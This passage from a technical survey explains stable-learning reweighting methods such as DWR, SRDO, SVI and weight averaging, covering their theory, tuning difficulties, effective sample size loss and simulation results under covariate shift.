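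Removing linear correlation among the features does not necessarily remove the correlation between V and the omitted term g(S), as the earlier example with a coefficient of 0.77 showed. Kuang and colleagues checked this in one simulated dataset, in which an unstable feature was strongly correlated with the omitted term. The learned weights removed the correlations among the features and greatly reduced that feature's correlation with the omitted term. This is encouraging, but how much the weights reduce that correlation depends on the data.

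When the weights and the regression are fitted together, lowering the weighted error can make the features more dependent. If the model relies partly on water at some stage, its largest errors are on the dog on land and the cat in water. With the coefficients held fixed, the quickest way to lower the weighted error is to reduce the weights of those two photographs, but they need more weight to break the link between dogs and water. The covariance penalty pushes their weights up, and the result depends on which effect is stronger. Global balancing regression has the same problem.

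Joint fitting also makes the weights depend on the outcome. If two examples have identical features but noise gives one an unusual outcome, that example will tend to get a lower weight. The relation between features and outcome in the weighted data may then differ from the original one. Xu and colleagues avoid this in their version of DWR by first choosing weights from the features alone. They minimise the squared covariances with penalties on the weights, then run the weighted regression. They also prove that weights that depend only on the features leave P(Y | X) unchanged.

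### The sample reweighted decorrelation operator

SRDO, from the 2019 paper by Shen and colleagues, has a different starting point. It first constructs data in which the features are independent, and then weights the real examples to resemble those data:

1. Make a new table of the same size as the real one. Fill each cell with a value drawn at random from the same column of the real table. Every column keeps roughly its original distribution, but a row no longer has any connection between its entries.
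2. Put the two tables together and train a classifier to tell new rows from real ones.
3. For each real row x, take the odds that the classifier gives for "new", P(new | x) / P(real | x), as the weight.
4. Divide all the weights by their mean, so that they average 1.

The odds are the right quantity because of Bayes' theorem. When the two tables are equally large, the odds for a row x equal the density of x in the new table divided by its density in the real one. If the classifier is accurate, the weight is therefore

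w(x) = P(x₁) · P(x₂) · … · P(xₚ) / P(x₁, x₂, …, xₚ),

the same ratio as in the worked example, now for any number of features.

The table below shows the steps applied to the eight photographs. For simplicity, each column is shuffled, so every value appears exactly as often as before.

| Row | Real shape | Real background | Shuffled shape | Shuffled background | P(new) for the real row | Weight |
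|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dog | water | cat | water | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 2 | dog | water | dog | land | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 3 | dog | water | dog | water | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 4 | dog | land | cat | land | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 5 | cat | water | dog | water | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 6 | cat | land | cat | water | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 7 | cat | land | cat | land | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 8 | cat | land | dog | land | 0.40 | 0.67 |

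A dog in water appears three times among the real rows and twice among the shuffled ones, so a classifier that only counts rows gives it a probability of 2/5 of being new, and odds of 2/3. A dog on land appears once among the real rows and twice among the shuffled ones, so its probability is 2/3 and its odds are 2. The weights already average 1, so step 4 changes nothing.

This shuffle happened to produce each combination exactly twice, which only about half of all random shuffles of eight rows do. After a less even shuffle, the weights would leave some correlation or even reverse it. The randomness matters less as the table grows.

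The classifier must be able to represent interactions between features, because the two tables have nearly identical columns and differ only in how the values combine. A logistic regression that adds up separate effects of shape and background could not distinguish the tables, since dogs are equally common in both and so is water. It would give every row a probability of 0.5 and a weight of 1, leaving the dependence unchanged. Xu and colleagues, following the official code, use a neural network with two hidden layers of 30 and 10 units.

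A classifier can also be too flexible. With continuous features, almost every row is unique, so a large enough network could memorise which rows are real. The odds would then be close to zero for every real row, and after division by the mean, the weights would mostly reflect chance variation in training. Xu and colleagues limit the effect of extreme weights by clipping them to between 1/γ and γ, with γ set to 5, 10 or 20. Clipping leaves some of the dependence in place when the correct weight lies outside that range.

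For regression, SRDO does not use the outcome. Shen and colleagues describe it as a way to prepare the data before applying least squares, the lasso or another standard method.

The weights need an adjustment for classification because logistic regression, close to its solution, behaves like a least-squares regression in which each example has a built-in weight of p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. For the features to be uncorrelated once these built-in weights are included, the sample weight has to be the odds divided by p(1 − p). A preliminary model has to supply p, so the sample weights now depend on the outcome. With odds of 1, an example with p = 0.5 gets a weight of 4, while an example with p = 0.99 gets a weight of 101. Shen and colleagues suggest ignoring examples that the preliminary model predicts correctly with high confidence, because they make the weights so variable.

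### How the algorithms differ

In the table below, n is the number of examples, p the number of features and d the width of the autoencoder's widest hidden layer.

| | Global balancing | Deep global balancing | DWR | SRDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence removed | Differences in the other features' means | Differences in mean codes | Linear correlation within pairs | All kinds, if the classifier is accurate |
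| Features | Binary | Binary | Binary or continuous | Binary or continuous |
| Outcome | Binary | Binary | Continuous | Continuous or binary |
| Outcome affects the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the original version | Only in classification |
| Computing cost | n·p² per iteration | n·p·d per iteration | n·p² per iteration | One classifier, trained on 2n rows |
| Settings to tune | 5 limits | 7 limits, plus the network | 4 limits | The classifier and any clipping |

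The difference in the first row can matter even when every pair of features is independent. Suppose S₁ and S₂ are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The outcome is Y = S₁·S₂, and V equals S₁·S₂ in 90% of the training examples and −S₁·S₂ in the rest. V is then independent of S₁ and independent of S₂. With equal weights, the imbalance that global balancing minimizes and the covariances that DWR minimizes are already zero, so neither method has anything to correct. But least squares on S₁, S₂ and V gives V a coefficient of 0.8, because V is a good proxy for the product S₁·S₂, which the regression omits. With an accurate classifier, SRDO would give the rare examples, where V = −S₁·S₂, a weight of 5 and the others a weight of 0.56, which would reduce V's coefficient to zero.

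An analyst can repair the pairwise methods by adding products of features as extra columns. Kuang and colleagues say in their 2018 paper that this is easy to incorporate. The formula is easy to extend, but the computation becomes much slower. Eighty features have 3,160 pairwise products, and adding them makes each iteration take about 1,600 times as long if running time grows with the square of the number of columns. SRDO doesn't need the extra columns, but its classifier has to learn the relevant combinations from the data, which becomes harder as the number of features grows. *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence* notes more generally that perfect independence is difficult to reach in a finite sample.

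SRDO also has the practical advantage that its classifier can compute a weight for any row, including rows that were not in the training data. Global balancing regression and DWR learn a separate weight for each training example, so they don't provide weights for new examples.

### The tuning problem

All these methods have settings that control how strongly they enforce independence between features. In their 2020 paper, Kuang and colleagues tried five values, from 0.01 to 100, for each of DWR's four settings, or 625 combinations if they tested every one. As they increased the penalty on correlation, average error and stability error both fell until the penalty reached 10, then rose slightly. In the 2018 paper, a stronger balancing penalty lowered both errors at first, but beyond a certain point average error slowly rose while stability error kept falling. The best setting therefore depends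 on how much accuracy the analyst will give up for stability.

Settings are usually chosen by cross-validation, but its held-out examples come from the training environment, where V is still a helpful proxy. Cross-validation has the same weakness when used to choose a model. In the worked example with Y = S², it would lead to no weighting at all. Seeing the benefit of weighting would require data from other environments, which the problem as posed excludes.

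The papers deal with this in different ways. In the 2018 paper, Kuang and colleagues make artificial validation environments by resampling the training data unevenly. They first run their algorithm and treat features with small estimated effects as unstable, then vary the distribution of those features. They choose the settings that minimise

Average error + 5 × Stability error.

The two models compared earlier, with average errors of 0.20 and 0.22, score about 1.07 and 0.32. The second model's score is much better, despite its higher average error.

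This procedure needs no outside data, but it is circular. If the algorithm fails to shrink the coefficient of an unstable feature, the procedure treats that feature as stable and doesn't vary it across the artificial environments, so the validation scores can't be used to detect the mistake. The procedure works best when the initial run has already separated most of the stable features from the unstable ones.

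Other experiments choose settings using data from additional environments. For image classification, Shen and colleagues trained on three contexts, such as dogs on grass or on a beach, chose settings on a fourth and tested on a fifth. In the 2020 paper's air-quality study, Kuang and colleagues trained on data from one US state, chose settings on states 1 to 4 and tested on all ten states, including those four. This is a reasonable way to find good settings, but it requires labelled data from a second environment, which an analyst could also use for invariant learning.

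Shen and colleagues (2019) keep to the original problem and tune by cross-validation within the training environment, which for house prices, for example, contains only houses built between 1900 and 1919. SRDO depends less on tuning than DWR does, because its target distribution is fixed in advance and no setting trades independence directly against prediction error. The analyst still has to choose a classifier, and ordinary cross-validation of the final predictions would favour one too weak to remove the dependence.

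SRDO can weight new rows, so a partial solution is to weight the held-out errors as well. The weighted error estimates how a model would perform in an environment where the features are independent. In the worked example, weighting the held-out errors raises the unweighted model's error from 0.16 to 0.39 but leaves the weighted model's at 0.22, so the comparison now favours the weighted model. However, the estimate depends on the classifier's accuracy, because any dependence the classifier misses will remain in the weighted validation data too.

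## What do the proofs guarantee, and under which assumptions?

With real data, all these algorithms only approximate independence. Xu and colleagues analyze the ideal case, where the weights are exactly right and the data unlimited. They treat independence weighting as a form of feature selection, which fits a weighted least-squares regression and keeps the features with nonzero coefficients. They prove which features are kept.

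### The smallest sufficient set

The definition of stable features given earlier leaves some room for choice. If the shape features are enough to predict the label, then the shape features together with water are also enough, so water could count as stable. Xu and colleagues remove this ambiguity by defining the minimal stable variable set. This is a set S of inputs that satisfies

E(Y | S) = E(Y | X)

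in the training distribution, where X contains all the inputs, and from which no feature can be dropped without breaking the equation.

If every combination of feature values can occur, there is only one minimal set of features sufficient to predict the mean outcome. Suppose that A and B together are sufficient, and that A and C are too. For any values a, b and c, the prediction from (a, b) must then equal the prediction from (a, c). Changing b while holding a and c fixed does not change the second prediction, so it cannot change the first. A alone is therefore sufficient. In general, the features that two sufficient sets share are themselves sufficient, so there cannot be two different minimal sets. The argument does not hold when some combinations never occur. For example, if the inputs include the same temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit, either one is enough alone, but the two sets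 share no features.

Covariate shift leaves the mean outcome given all the inputs unchanged, so a set of features that is sufficient in training is also sufficient in the test environment. Xu and colleagues assume a learner that can represent any function of the inputs, and prove that a set of features allows the best possible predictions in the test environment exactly when it contains the minimal stable set.

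This result does not favour the minimal set over the full set of inputs, which contains the minimal set. With unlimited data, a learner that flexible would gain nothing from selection. The argument for a small set depends on the data or the model being limited. In the linear regression example using the error formula from Ge and colleagues, two inputs with a correlation of 0.99 in training and 0 in the test data had a trace of about 100. If one of them is unstable and the analyst drops it, the trace is 1, so the extra error is about a hundred times smaller. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) proves a related advantage for ordinary importance weighting. If a shorter summary of the inputs is sufficient for prediction, estimating the density ratio on that summary gives an upper bound on the error that shrinks faster as the data grow.

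The minimal stable set is always contained in the Markov boundary, a standard concept in causal discovery. The Markov boundary is the smallest set of features that makes the outcome Y independent of all the others, so it preserves the whole distribution of Y and not only its mean. Suppose X₁ determines the mean of Y and X₂ determines only how widely Y varies around that mean. Both features are in the Markov boundary, but only X₁ is in the minimal stable set, because X₂ does not help to predict the mean. Xu and colleagues note that finding the Markov boundary usually requires tests of conditional independence, which are notoriously difficult, whereas a weighted regression needs none.

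### Why unstable features get a coefficient of zero

The first main result, Theorem 5.1, covers any weights that depend only on the features and make them mutually independent. With unlimited data, every feature outside the minimal stable set then gets a coefficient of exactly zero. Suppose Y = f(S) + noise, where the noise has mean zero whatever the inputs are, and let V be a feature outside S. The proof has four steps:

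1. The weights depend only on the features, so they do not change the distribution of Y at any given input. The noise still has mean zero everywhere, and its weighted covariance with V is zero.
2. V is independent of S in the weighted data, so it is uncorrelated with every function of S, including f(S).
3. The weighted covariance of V with Y is the sum of these two covariances, which is zero.
4. When features are uncorrelated, the least-squares coefficient of each one is its covariance with Y divided by its own variance. For V, this is zero.

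Because the function f can have any shape, a linear regression can pick the right features to discard even when the true relation is far from linear. Step 1 excludes the original version of DWR, whose weights depend on the outcome, but not the version that chooses the weights first.

### When a stable feature also gets zero

The corresponding result for stable features, Theorem 5.2, is weaker. For each feature in the minimal stable set, some valid weighting gives that feature a non-zero coefficient. Xu and colleagues prove this by constructing a separate weighting for each feature, using the true relation between inputs and outcome. An analyst who doesn't know that relation cannot carry out the construction. The theorem also does not guarantee that a single weighting gives all the stable features non-zero coefficients.

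A stable feature can therefore disappear. Let S be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let Y = S². The covariance of S and Y is

E(S³) − E(S)·E(S²) = 0 − 0 × 2/3 = 0,

so S gets a coefficient of zero, although it determines Y completely. The rise on one side of zero cancels the fall on the other. The regression selects no features and predicts 2/3 for every example. When S was 0, 1 or 2 in the earlier example, the same function gave it a coefficient of 2.

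SRDO cannot avoid this failure, because its target distribution keeps each feature's marginal distribution, so S stays symmetric. Other valid weights can avoid it. Doubling the weight of examples with S = 1, for instance, gives S a coefficient of 1/11, or about 0.09.

Interactions cause the same problem. In the earlier example with Y = S₁·S₂, where S₁ and S₂ are each +1 or −1, SRDO's weights bring V's coefficient to zero, but the coefficients of S₁ and S₂ are also zero. The example also shows that the second theorem needs a small correction. Xu and colleagues fit the regression without an intercept and count weights as valid only if every feature has a weighted mean of zero. S₁ then has a coefficient of zero for every valid weighting, which contradicts the theorem. The weights constructed in their proof don't have to satisfy the zero-mean rule. Dropping the rule and adding an intercept resolves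 the contradiction. If examples with S₂ = 1 then get three quarters of the total weight, S₁ gets a coefficient of 0.5.

Xu and colleagues describe such failures as very rare. Exact cancellation is a coincidence, but U-shaped relations and interactions are common. For example, a patient's risk may rise when body temperature is either too high or too low. A coefficient close to zero is also hard to distinguish from zero in a finite sample.

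### Linear selection and nonlinear models

These theorems allow the true relation to be nonlinear, but the fitted model has to be linear. *RE-SORT* (2023), a paper on a method for predicting clicks, cites them to support weighting the training data for a nonlinear model, a case the theorems do not cover.

Part of the first result carries over. If S and V are independent in the weighted data, the average error of any model h(S, V) equals the average, over the values of V, of its error with V fixed at each value. For at least one value, that error is no higher than the average, and fixing V at that value gives a model that ignores V. A neural network can absorb a fixed input into its other parameters, so with unlimited data, using V cannot improve the network's best weighted fit.

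However, training may not reach the best fit, and a model that ignores V can still be inaccurate. The weighted line in the worked example ignored V but had an error of 0.22 in both environments. To benefit fully from the selection, an analyst would have to fit a second, more flexible model to the chosen features.

### What the assumptions exclude

| Assumption | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| P(Y \| X) is the same in training and test | Any concept shift |
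| Training and test inputs have the same support, meaning the same set of possible values | Kinds of input that training never contains, such as an animal photographed indoors when all the training pictures are outdoors |
| Every combination of feature values has positive density in training | Features that constrain one another, such as copies, mutually exclusive categories, or a total next to its parts |
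| The best prediction under the chosen loss is the mean outcome | Absolute error, for which the median is best, and classification into three or more classes |

The first assumption also affects what counts as stable. If water carries information about the label that the shape features lack, it belongs to the minimal stable set by definition, and the theorems don't justify removing it.

Together, the second and third assumptions mean that the test data contain no new combinations of features, only combinations that have become more or less common. Xu and colleagues defend positive density by arguing that real data always contain some uncertainty. That is reasonable for noisy measurements, but many tables contain columns that are exact functions of others. The assumption also rules out an obvious remedy for the symmetric example, adding S² as a feature, because S determines S² and no weights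 can make the two independent.

Positive density is also a condition on the population, not the sample. A combination of feature values that occurs once in a million examples satisfies the condition, but a training set of ten thousand examples probably won't contain it.

### Finite data and imperfect weights

Theorem 5.3 bounds how far the estimated coefficients can be from the ones that exact weights and unlimited data would give. The bound has two main parts. The first comes from the finite sample and shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples. It is larger when there are more features, more noise, a worse linear fit or a larger maximum weight, and when the weighted features are still nearly collinear. The second comes from errors in the weights, and more data reduce it only if they also make the weights more accurate. With DWR they may not, because its weights may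 never approach any that make the features independent.

Because the ideal coefficients of the unstable features are zero, the bound also limits how large their estimated coefficients can be. But it applies only if the weights are quite accurate. For d features with variance 1 in both the original and the weighted data, the root mean square error of the weights must be below 1/d. With ten features, the error must be below 0.1, for weights that average 1. The exact weights in the worked example, which had only two features, ranged from 0.41 to 6.33.

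In practice, unstable features keep small coefficients, and someone has to decide which ones are small enough to ignore. *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence* proposes a penalty that sets small coefficients to zero, and supports it with a theorem that assumes the stable and unstable features are only weakly correlated. Specifically, if we regress each unstable feature on the stable ones, reverse the sign of each slope whose stable feature has a negative true effect, and add up all the slopes, the total for every unstable feature must lie strictly between −1 and 1. The theorem states that, under this condition, the lasso selects exactly the stable features with a probability that approaches 1 as the sample size grows.

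The theorem also requires the omitted nonlinear term to be uncorrelated with the unstable features, which its proof takes for granted. In the worked example, V's slope on S is 0.68 after both features are rescaled to variance 1, which meets the earlier condition. But the theorem's penalty becomes negligible relative to the sample size, so the lasso approaches ordinary least squares, which does not remove V. Weighting therefore still has to remove the correlation between V and the omitted term. The penalty can then handle the remaining correlation between V and S.

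### The simulation

Xu and colleagues tested feature selection on artificial data with ten features, five of them stable. The outcome was the sum of a linear function of the stable features, a nonlinear term and noise. In one version, the nonlinear term was the product of three stable features, divided by four. In the other, it was the output of a small neural network with random parameters.

They created a spurious correlation with the same kind of selective sampling as Kuang and colleagues' 2020 simulations, which favours examples whose unstable features lie close to f(S). The sampling acted on two unstable features, and a bias parameter r set its strength. At r = 1.5, an example in which one of these features differs from f(S) by 1 is about 58 times less likely to be selected than one in which it equals f(S). At r = 3, it is 59,049 times less likely. Such combinations of feature values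 still have positive density, but a training set of 10,000 examples will contain hardly any.

Each method ranked the features, and a neural network then learned to predict the outcome from the top five. The bias varied in strength across the ten test environments and was reversed in half of them, where the two unstable features tracked −f(S) instead of f(S). Overall, DWR and SRDO found the stable features more reliably than eight other selection methods, including the lasso and random forests, and led to networks with lower and more consistent errors. DWR handled the product term well, but with the neural-network outcome it failed to find the stable features when the training bias was strong, while SRDO did much better. This fits the theory, because the proof requires independence and DWR removes only linear correlation.

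Xu and colleagues also varied how many of SRDO's top-ranked features the network received. SRDO ranked the five stable features first at all four levels of bias they tried, and the error on new environments was lowest with exactly those five. The network, which had only two hidden layers of five units each, predicted worse when unstable features were added, although a perfectly flexible learner with unlimited data would have ignored them.

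The design favoured the weighting methods in some respects. Every method kept exactly five features, so nobody had to choose a threshold. All the stable features had sizeable linear effects, between 1/3 and 1 in absolute value, which made the kind of cancellation in the symmetric example unlikely. Neighbouring stable features had a correlation of only about 0.24 before the selective sampling, so the weights had little harmless dependence to remove.

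SRDO's success also suggests that the finite-sample bound is very loose. This simulation has ten features confined to the range from −2 to 2. With weights of up to 20, the largest cap that Xu and colleagues tried, the bound is uninformative below about 16,000 examples, even if the weights are exact.

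## How much data does reweighting use up, and can the loss be reduced?

Independence weights reduce the influence of unstable features by giving rare examples more weight, so the fitted model depends heavily on a few examples. In the eight photographs, the dog on land and the cat in water together have half the total weight, so a wrong label on either counts three times as much as one on any of the other six.

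### Less bias, more noise

The earlier bound on the slopes from the 2019 paper by Shen and colleagues was for unlimited data. With a finite but large sample it has a second term. Up to constant factors, the error in the slopes is at most

δ/γ + (σ/γ) · √(mean of w² / n),

where δ is the largest misspecification, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and γ² is the smallest eigenvalue of the weighted covariance matrix. The first term is bias, which more data cannot reduce but weighting can, by raising γ. The second term comes from noise. Because the weights average 1, their mean square is 1 if they are all equal and larger if they are not. Shen and colleagues conclude that weighting generally lowers the bias and raises the variance. In their own simulation it did not improve predictions at 500 examples.

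Although γ appears in both terms, the Gauss–Markov theorem shows that if the noise has the same variance everywhere, no weights give less noisy slopes than equal weights do.

The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size, from a formula by the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

For weights that average 1, the effective sample size is n divided by the mean squared weight. The eight photographs' weights sum to 8 and the squares of those weights sum to 10.67, so they count as 64 / 10.67 = 6 photographs.

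In the worked example with Y = S², the mean squared weight across the six combinations of S and V is 2.58, so 1,000 reweighted examples count as about 388 unweighted ones. More than half of that 2.58 comes from the combination S = 2 and V = 0, which makes up only 3.3% of the data.

This figure describes the precision of a weighted average. The slopes lose less precision because the correlation between S and V already makes the ordinary least-squares slopes imprecise. If we add noise to the example, weighting multiplies the variance that noise causes in S's slope by 1.6 and in V's slope by 1.4. Weighted slopes from 1,000 observations are then about as precise as ordinary slopes from 620 observations for S and 720 for V.

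Weighting reduces error only when the sample is large enough relative to the noise. In a new environment where S and V are independent, the unweighted model has an average squared error of 0.39 even with unlimited data, compared with 0.22 for the weighted model. Noise with standard deviation σ adds about 4.7σ²/n to the unweighted model's error and 8.1σ²/n to the weighted model's, so weighting gives the lower error once n, the number of examples, exceeds about 20σ². That threshold is about 500 examples when σ is 5. When σ is 1, it is about 20, but a sample that small would usually lack at least one of the three rare combinations, and then no weights could make S and V independent.

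Making the weights less extreme is a compromise. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) shows that the mean squared weight controls the variance of a weighted loss, which justifies penalising squared weights or clipping or tempering the weights. Tempering raises every weight to a power between 0 and 1. The table shows the effect of taking the square root of each weight in the worked example.

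| Weights | Effective size of 1,000 examples | Coefficient of V | Squared error in training | Squared error after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| Square roots of the exact weights | 821 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Exact | 388 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Using the square roots of the exact weights removes more than half of V's coefficient, with less than a third of the loss in effective sample size that the exact weights cause. Most of the loss from the exact weights comes from removing the last part of the dependence.

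### More features, more missing combinations

The loss of data can grow exponentially with the number of features. Suppose a dataset contains five pairs of features like S and V, each pair independent of the others. The exact weight of an example is then the product of five weights, one for each pair. The mean squared weight is 2.58⁵, or about 114, so a sample of 1,000 examples has an effective size of about 9.

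With many features, most combinations of values never occur. Even if all 1,048,576 combinations of twenty binary features were equally likely, seeing each one at least once would take about 15 million examples on average.

Kuang et al. (2018) relate the number of missing combinations to the imbalance that remains after weighting. To measure imbalance, they compare each feature's weighted mean between examples with and without each other feature, and take the largest difference. By their formula, the imbalance is 0 if no combination is missing, 0.5 if a quarter are missing and 1, the maximum, if half or more are. Averaged over possible datasets, the imbalance falls as the sample grows and rises with the number of features. A sample of 4,000 with twenty features lacks at least 99.6% of the combinations, so the formula gives an imbalance of 1.

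Kuang and colleagues state these values as exact, but the values describe a worst case. An imbalance of 1 means that two features always differ or always agree. Which combinations are missing matters as much as how many. For example, if only 000, 011, 101 and 110 occur among the eight combinations of three binary features, and they occur equally often, half the combinations are missing, yet any two features are exactly independent. The three are not jointly independent, because any two determine the third, but global balancing and decorrelated weighting regression (DWR) only try to balance pairs.

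This helps explain why the methods can work on samples far too small to achieve full independence. In simulations with 20 to 80 features and 1,000 to 4,000 examples, Kuang and colleagues found that global balancing gave more stable predictions than unweighted logistic regression. Their deep version had a greater advantage when examples were scarce relative to features. The sample reweighted decorrelation operator (SRDO) aims for full independence, so missing combinations are a more serious problem for it.

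### Wasted effort among the stable features

Much of this loss may bring no benefit. Suppose two stable features each take the values +1 and −1 equally often and have a correlation of 0.9, while the spurious feature V is independent of both. No reweighting is needed, but weights that make all three features independent have a mean square of 1 / (1 − 0.9²), or about 5.3, which reduces an effective sample size of 1,000 to about 190.

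Continuous features can be worse. For two normally distributed features with correlation ρ, the mean square of the exact independence weights is

(1 − ρ²) / √(1 − 4ρ²).

For two jointly Gaussian features, reweighting the data to make them independent divides the effective sample size, in large samples, by 1.14 at a correlation of 0.3, 1.40 at 0.4 and 1.83 at 0.45. At 0.5 and above this factor is infinite, and the effective sample size becomes an ever smaller fraction of n as the data grow. An algorithm then has to leave some dependence in place or, like DWR, remove only linear correlation.

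The simulations in *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence* use normally distributed stable features with correlations of 0.9 before the selective sampling. In small samples, DWR's effective sample size fell to as little as a tenth of the actual one. At that rate, 1,000 examples would give an effective sample size of 100, or about ten per coefficient in a regression on ten features.

### Removing only the harmful dependence

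*Stable Learning via Differentiated Variable Decorrelation* (2020) proposes grouping features by how stable their correlations are across environments, then removing correlations only between groups. This requires inputs from several environments, but not their outcomes. Ears and noses appear together in every collection of dog photographs, so they would belong to one group. Water appears with ears in only some collections, so it would belong to another.

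Unlabelled data are often easy to collect, but using several environments departs from the original problem, which has only one training environment. The grouping can also fail if the available environments are too similar. If dogs usually appear in water in every environment, the method may group water with ears, and the weights will then not remove the dependence between them.

Sparse variable independence (SVI) instead infers the groups from the training data, including the outcome. For linear models it works as follows:

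1. Learn weights with DWR, treating all pairs of features alike.
2. Fit a weighted model in which each feature is multiplied by a "gate" between 0 and 1, with a penalty on the expected number of open gates. The result for feature j is a number μⱼ, which serves as the probability that the feature is stable.
3. Learn new weights, but multiply the covariance of features j and k by 1 − μⱼμₖ before squaring it.
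4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds, then keep the features whose μ exceeds a threshold and fit an ordinary unweighted model to them.

If μ is 0.9 for both features in a pair, the multiplier is 0.19, and the pair keeps only 3.6% of its original importance in the penalty. If one μ is 0.9 and the other is 0.1, the pair keeps 83%. If both are 0.1, meaning both features look unstable, the pair keeps 98%, so SVI still uses up data removing correlations among the unstable features.

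The last step does the most to preserve the sample size because it fits the final model with every example at full weight. Uneven weights can therefore harm only the choice of features. However, an unstable feature that passes the threshold gets an ordinary, unweighted coefficient. The rounds can also reinforce a mistake. If V looks stable early on, the algorithm nearly stops removing its correlation with S, which helps V keep looking stable. The paper does not prove that the procedure converges, but in its experiments the coefficients of the unstable features shrank over the rounds.

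With 1,000 training examples, the mean error across test environments was 0.435 for ordinary least squares, 0.586 for DWR and 0.356 for SVI. A version of SVI that stopped after one round reached 0.374, so most of the improvement over DWR comes from selecting features and refitting, and much less comes from preserving the correlations among stable features. Selecting features with gates on unweighted data gave an error of 0.498, which is worse than least squares, so the selection step also needed the weights.

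### Averaging several sets of weights

*Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* still removes dependence between all features but makes the weights less erratic. Its method, SAWA, runs a weighting algorithm ten times from different random starting values, averages each example's ten weights and then fits the regression. Computing the weights requires neither environment labels nor the outcome, and the ten runs can be done in parallel. More than ten runs brought almost no further improvement.

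DWR's weights can be averaged because many sets of weights can remove the same correlations. If every weighted mean and covariance must be zero, each requirement is a linear equation in the weights, so the average of several solutions is also a solution. With ten features and more than 56 examples, there are infinitely many solutions if there are any.

Averaging makes the weights more even because random differences between runs partly cancel. Suppose each run's weights have a mean square of 4, of which 2.5 comes from differences that are independent between runs. Averaging ten runs reduces that part to 0.25 and the total to 1.75, so the effective size of 1,000 examples rises from 250 to 571. The remaining 1.5 is common to all the runs, so further averaging cannot remove it.

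For DWR, minimizing the sum of squared weights is a more direct way to increase the effective sample size than averaging solutions. Among all weights that satisfy the linear equations and have the same sum, exactly one set has the smallest sum of squares, and no average of solutions can have a larger effective sample size. The original DWR already limits the mean squared weight for this reason, so averaging may partly make up for random starting values or a penalty that is too weak.

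The main linear simulation tests these methods in a setting where full decorrelation uses up a lot of the data. The stable features have correlations of 0.9 with one another, and the unstable features have correlations of 0.1 with one another. The outcome is a linear function of the stable features plus a product of three of them, and the fitted models omit this product. Training uses one environment with bias parameter r = 2.1, and the test environments include some in which the spurious correlation is reversed. The table gives the mean error across test environments, with the standard deviation across environments in brackets.

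| Method | 1,000 examples | 2,000 examples | 15,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.393 (0.057) | 0.388 (0.048) | 0.382 (0.045) |
| DWR | 0.600 (0.054) | 0.464 (0.038) | 0.391 (0.038) |
| DWR, averaged | 0.507 (0.039) | 0.407 (0.035) | 0.375 (0.026) |
| SRDO | 0.405 (0.034) | 0.410 (0.028) | 0.428 (0.030) |
| SRDO, averaged | 0.392 (0.036) | 0.407 (0.022) | 0.418 (0.030) |
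| SVI | 0.376 (0.028) | 0.380 (0.028) | 0.409 (0.064) |
| SVI, averaged | 0.359 (0.016) | 0.376 (0.015) | 0.340 (0.012) |

At 1,000 examples, DWR's mean error is about 50% higher than that of least squares. Averaging removes less than half of the difference. Even at 15,000 examples, DWR has a lower mean error than least squares only with averaging, and only by 0.007.

DWR's error varies less across environments at all three sample sizes, but at 1,000 examples it is consistently high, reaching 0.701 in the worst environment, compared with 0.502 for least squares. DWR also does worse at that size on the tuning score from Kuang and colleagues' 2018 paper, which is average error plus five times stability error. It scores 0.87, against 0.68 for least squares. With averaging, DWR has the better score at 2,000 examples, 0.58 against 0.63.

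SRDO's mean error instead rises slightly with more data, which variance alone cannot explain. This may be because a classifier trained on more data comes closer to the exact weights, which are extremely uneven when correlations are as strong as 0.9. The SVI figures also need some caution because at least one must be wrong. For the averaged version at 2,000 examples, the paper reports a maximum error of 0.353, which is below the mean of 0.376.

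### When weighting beats least squares

In a second simulation, the correlations are 0.7 within both groups of features.

| Method | 1,000 examples, r = 2.1 | 1,000 examples, r = 2.5 | 2,000 examples, r = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.532 (0.158) | 0.602 (0.218) | 0.602 (0.217) |
| DWR | 0.519 (0.055) | 0.861 (0.146) | 0.682 (0.040) |
| DWR, averaged | 0.516 (0.051) | 0.853 (0.127) | 0.563 (0.035) |
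| SRDO | 0.460 (0.072) | 0.488 (0.089) | 0.496 (0.049) |
| SRDO, averaged | 0.455 (0.057) | 0.465 (0.073) | 0.488 (0.026) |
| SVI | 0.518 (0.133) | 0.706 (0.263) | 0.458 (0.050) |
| SVI, averaged | 0.456 (0.067) | 0.653 (0.222) | 0.439 (0.056) |

SRDO now beats least squares in every column, even with 1,000 examples and no averaging. Least squares has a much larger error to correct here, and doubling the data from 1,000 to 2,000 at r = 2.5 does not reduce it, as expected if the error is bias. The correlations within S are also weaker than before, so removing them should use up less of the data. Both changed at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to SRDO's advantage.

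With 1,000 examples and r = 2.5, averaging barely helps DWR, whose error falls from 0.861 to 0.853, and SVI does worse than least squares. SVI's result is consistent with its design, which does not preserve correlations among unstable features and keeps the full coefficient of any unstable feature it selects by mistake. With 2,000 examples, SVI has a lower mean error than either DWR or SRDO.

Averaging matters more in the nonlinear simulation, where a larger neural network generates the outcome and a smaller one predicts it. At 15,000 examples, the mean error was 0.221 for an unweighted network, 0.244 for SRDO and 0.163 for SRDO with averaging. Selecting features with unweighted gates gave 0.177, so even with this much data, SRDO needed averaging to beat either unweighted method. A nonlinear version of SVI, which selects features using SRDO's weights, had a still lower error of 0.130.

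Averaging also helped on real data. When models trained only on white women predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, averaging improved their predictions most for groups of men. In predicting house prices, averaging lowered the error for houses built in most, but not all, of the later periods.

### One feature at a time

A newer approach avoids full decorrelation altogether. Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, describe making all features uncorrelated at once as statistically challenging and often computationally infeasible when many are correlated. Their method, losaw, makes one target feature independent of the rest, using the weight

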